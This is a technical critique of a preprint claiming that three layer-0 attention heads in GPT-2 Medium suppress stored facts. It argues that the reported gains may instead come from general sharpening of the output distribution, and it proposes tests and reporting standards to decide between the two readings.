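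The first version of *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* specifies that the experiment zeroed the heads and used four sets of prompts with single-token answers: factual, negation, counterfactual and logic questions. Zeroing the heads raised the logit difference by 0.40 to 0.85, depending on the set, and lowered calibration error from 0.122 to 0.091. Later versions add scores for longer answers, which removing the heads also improved.

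The experiment has better controls than many in this field:

- **Random heads.** The effect was larger than at least 99% of the random baselines. Zeroing just any heads in layer 0 would therefore not produce it.
- **Bootstrap intervals.** The researcher resampled the prompts to estimate how much the gain might vary with other prompts of the same kind.
- **Path patching.** About 67% of head 0:2's effect ran through a route from layer 0 to layer 11.
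- **A second model.** In Mistral-7B, heads 0:22 and 0:23 play a similar part.
- **Different hardware.** The GPT-2 result from a Mac also held on CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, so a numerical quirk of one machine is an unlikely cause.

The random-head comparison depends on how the researcher chose the three heads. Sixteen heads form 560 groups of three. If someone picks the best group using the same prompts used in the comparison, that group will land in the top 1% even if all the differences are noise. The bootstrap doesn't correct for this, because it resamples prompts after the heads are fixed. The abstract doesn't mention held-out facts, so the three heads may still have been selected by chance, though a gain on four different sets makes this less likely.

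The path-patching result shows less about facts than it might seem to. Everything a layer-0 head contributes has to pass through the residual stream. Restoring the whole stream at layer 11, at every position, would therefore remove 100% of the effect for any layer-0 head. The 67% must refer to something narrower, such as the last position or the inputs to layer 11's own components. This would help locate the effect, but sharpening could take the same route as suppression of facts. (Layer 11 is the last layer in GPT-2 small but only about halfway through GPT-2 Medium.)

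### Does the evidence point to facts?

A head that lowered only stored answers should affect the score much more on factual questions than on logic questions, if the logic answers follow from the prompt. On negation questions, strengthening the stored answer should lower the score. The gain on all four sets therefore fits poorly with suppression of stored facts, unless the score always counted the stored fact as the right answer, even on the negation and counterfactual questions. The abstract calls the score "factual preference", which leaves this unclear.

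The entropy results are more revealing. *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* reports a change of −2.4 to −3.8 nats and describes the heads as flattening the output distribution, so the figures presumably give the fall in entropy after removal. *N* equally likely tokens have an entropy of ln *N* nats, so a fall of 2.4 nats is like dividing the number of equally likely tokens by about 11, and a fall of 3.8 nats is like dividing it by about 45.

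A toy vocabulary shows how sharpening could produce both results. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 6, the foil has 5, and each of 1,000 other tokens has 0. Removing one head multiplies every logit by 1.4, and removing another raises only the right answer's logit, by 0.4.

| | Intact | All logits multiplied by 1.4 | Only the answer raised by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
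| Entropy in nats | 5.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Probability of the answer | 26% | 68% | 34% |

Sharpening and raising only the answer's logit both increase the logit difference by 0.4. But sharpening lowers the entropy by 3.4 nats, which is within the reported range, while raising only the answer's logit lowers it by just 0.5 nats.

This contrast doesn't depend much on the toy numbers. The largest reported gain in the answer's logit is 0.85. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a gain of that size could lower the entropy by at most about 2.3 nats, even if all the other tokens were equally likely. The smallest reported fall in entropy is larger than that. So unless the effect varied enormously between prompts, removing the heads must have changed the logits of many tokens besides the answer.

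The size of the fall in entropy also shows how uncertain the model was to begin with. Entropy can't be negative, so the intact model must have averaged at least 3.8 nats on the most affected set. For comparison, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports an average loss of 2.81 nats for GPT-2 Medium on ordinary web text, and a well-calibrated model's average entropy is about equal to its average loss. The model therefore seems not to have strongly favored any one answer to many of these questions. A larger logit difference between two tokens could still leave a third token ranked first.

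Sharpening could also explain the better calibration. If the intact model is underconfident on these questions, making every prediction more confident will lower the calibration error. It can also improve the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) and the negative log-likelihood. Both improved in the experiment.

The heads may still make the model hedge, since a head that flattens every output is hedging in a fairly literal sense. The disputed claim is that this makes the model less factual. Stolfo and colleagues' work on entropy neurons shows that a model can hedge and still give mostly the same answers.

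The preprint also connects the heads to a theorem by Kalai and colleagues about why calibrated models hallucinate. That theorem is about a model's output probabilities and can't be used to tell which heads produce them, so it adds little support for this mechanism.

### What counts against sharpening

Two results in the preprint are hard to explain if removal multiplies all the logits by one factor.

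In Mistral-7B, another head opposes the suppressor pair on logic tasks. Uniform sharpening would raise the average score on every task where the right answer already scored higher than the foil, so an effect that depends on the task suggests something more specific. But if the foil scored higher on the logic questions, sharpening would lower the average score there, so the evidence depends on Mistral's scores with no heads removed. Selection may also contribute, because the 32 heads in Mistral's first layer form 496 possible pairs.

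The other result comes from steering, where the researcher adjusted the model along a direction taken from a head's value and output matrices. The logit difference and calibration changed smoothly, without harm to the non-target questions. Small adjustments are less likely than zeroing to give later layers an unfamiliar input, so this result weakens the case for disturbance as the whole explanation. It would also count strongly against sharpening if the scores on the non-target questions had stayed the same, but "without harm" could equally mean that they improved.

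The different gains on the four sets are compatible with either reading. If removal multiplied the logits by 1.4, gains of 0.40 and 0.85 would require average logit differences of 1.0 and 2.1 in the intact model. If the set with the largest gain had started with a small or negative difference, simple sharpening couldn't explain that gain. The abstract gives the changes in score but not the starting values.

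### Tests that would decide the case

The easiest test is to plot each prompt's logit difference after ablation against its logit difference before. A slope above 1 with no upward shift would support sharpening, while an upward shift on prompts where the foil led would support the preprint's account. The researcher could then match the intact model's entropy to the ablated model's and check whether ablation still gives an extra gain. If that gain was large on factual questions and close to zero on logic questions, the claim about factuality would be much stronger.

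Zeroing is riskiest in early layers. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation, and again with the heads' outputs replaced by those from matched prompts, would show whether the gain comes from losing the information the heads read or from losing a constant that later layers depend on. If most of the gain remains under mean ablation, early-layer breakage becomes a less likely explanation.

Another test is to remove the layer-0 heads while holding the final MLP's output at its value in the intact model. Lv and colleagues found that the constant part of this output in GPT-2 Medium points away from the right capital and towards an average token, as it does in GPT-2 small. They call their hypothesis about this MLP anecdotal because they tested it only in the GPT-2 family. If the layer-0 heads act by strengthening this effect, holding the MLP's output fixed should cancel much of the fall in entropy.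 The heads would then be contributing to a general control on confidence.

Baroni and colleagues offer a way to test the role of normalisation. They replaced the varying divisor in every normalisation layer with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the models to work without the varying divisor. They released the resulting models for all four sizes of GPT-2, along with versions fine-tuned for the same number of steps with normalisation left in place. For GPT-2 Medium, the loss on web text was 2.764 without normalisation and 2.739 with it, which is close enough to make comparing the two models useful.

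Normalisation can have a large effect on single heads. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution, which holds the divisor fixed, with the change in the logits when they subtracted a head's output and recalculated the divisor. The two measurements differed on average by 49% of the effect's size (95% interval 30% to 66%). In the model without normalisation, the two measurements agreed exactly.

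A researcher could zero heads 0:2, 0:4 and 0:7 in both versions of GPT-2 Medium:

| With normalisation | Without normalisation | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | No gain | The gain needs normalisation somewhere in the model |
| Gain | Gain | Rescaling by the divisor isn't necessary for the gain |
| No gain | Either | Fine-tuning changed the heads, so the pair can't settle the question |

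The test has limits. Baroni and colleagues warn that the new models only resemble the originals. Their procedure also removes normalisation from every layer, so the test can't isolate the effect of the final normalisation. Even without normalisation, removing the heads could sharpen the output by making later layers write larger vectors, so the entropy-matched comparison would still be necessary.

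Finally, a claim that the heads make a trade-off needs evidence that they also help somewhere. On the preprint's questions, removing them improved both the preference for the right answer and the calibration, so they seem to do only harm there. If they hedge usefully, removing them should raise the loss on ordinary text. If that loss falls too, it is harder to explain why training would have kept them.

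For now, general sharpening seems the more likely explanation for most of the gain, though disturbance of later layers is a serious possibility. Zeroing the three heads raised the logit difference on four sets of short questions by more than zeroing random layer-0 heads did, and it made the model's predictions much more concentrated. These results don't yet show that the heads suppress facts.

### How strongly to word the claim

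| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| One sweep, with one score and one replacement value | "Removal raised the score on these prompts." |
| A similar gain on held-out facts, larger than for random heads from the same layer | "Removal reliably raises this score on prompts of this kind." |
| Higher probability for the right answer across the whole vocabulary, beyond the effect of sharpening and under several replacement values | "Removal improves recall of these facts." |
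| A negative direct effect on the answer that comes from the subject's name and changes with the subject | "The head directly lowers the right answer on these prompts." |
| The same mechanism on held-out relations and ordinary text, with support from the weights, accounting for most of what the head does | "The head's function is suppression", with a statement of what it suppresses |

These claims differ in kind as well as in strength. A direct effect on the answer and a gain in recall can each occur without the other, so a researcher should report them separately.

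The preprint's abstract supports the second wording if the researcher chose the heads without using the test prompts, and only the first if not.

The best-supported claim about a suppressive head's function is that L10H7 in GPT-2 small suppresses copying. McDougall and colleagues use copy suppression to explain why earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that systematically favoured the wrong answer. Those studies measured a real effect, but they tested too few kinds of text to identify the rule behind it.

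Replicating an experiment supports its measurements more than its interpretation. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* repeated the work of Ortu and colleagues on false statements in GPT-2 and added a score based on probabilities. It confirmed that a few specialised heads, mostly in later layers, drive the competition between the two answers. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* also reproduced the effect of those heads, but found evidence against the idea that they detect falsehoods. Similarly, another laboratory could repeat the layer-0 experiment exactly and still be unable to tell sharpening from suppression.

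### What a report should contain

- The model, the heads, the token positions where they were removed, and the replacement value with its reference set.
- How many heads and groups the researcher tried, and which prompts determined the choice.
- Scores before and after removal for each relation, with separate logits for the answer and each foil. A change in score alone can't reveal sharpening.
- The answer's log-probability, the number of answers that changed in each direction, and the entropy, together with the result for an intact model matched on entropy.
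- Results on held-out facts, with paired uncertainty and random heads from the same layers.
- At least one other replacement value, and the direct effect alongside the total effect.
- The change in loss on ordinary text and in recall of other relations.
- The prompts and code, so that others can test explanations the researcher didn't consider.
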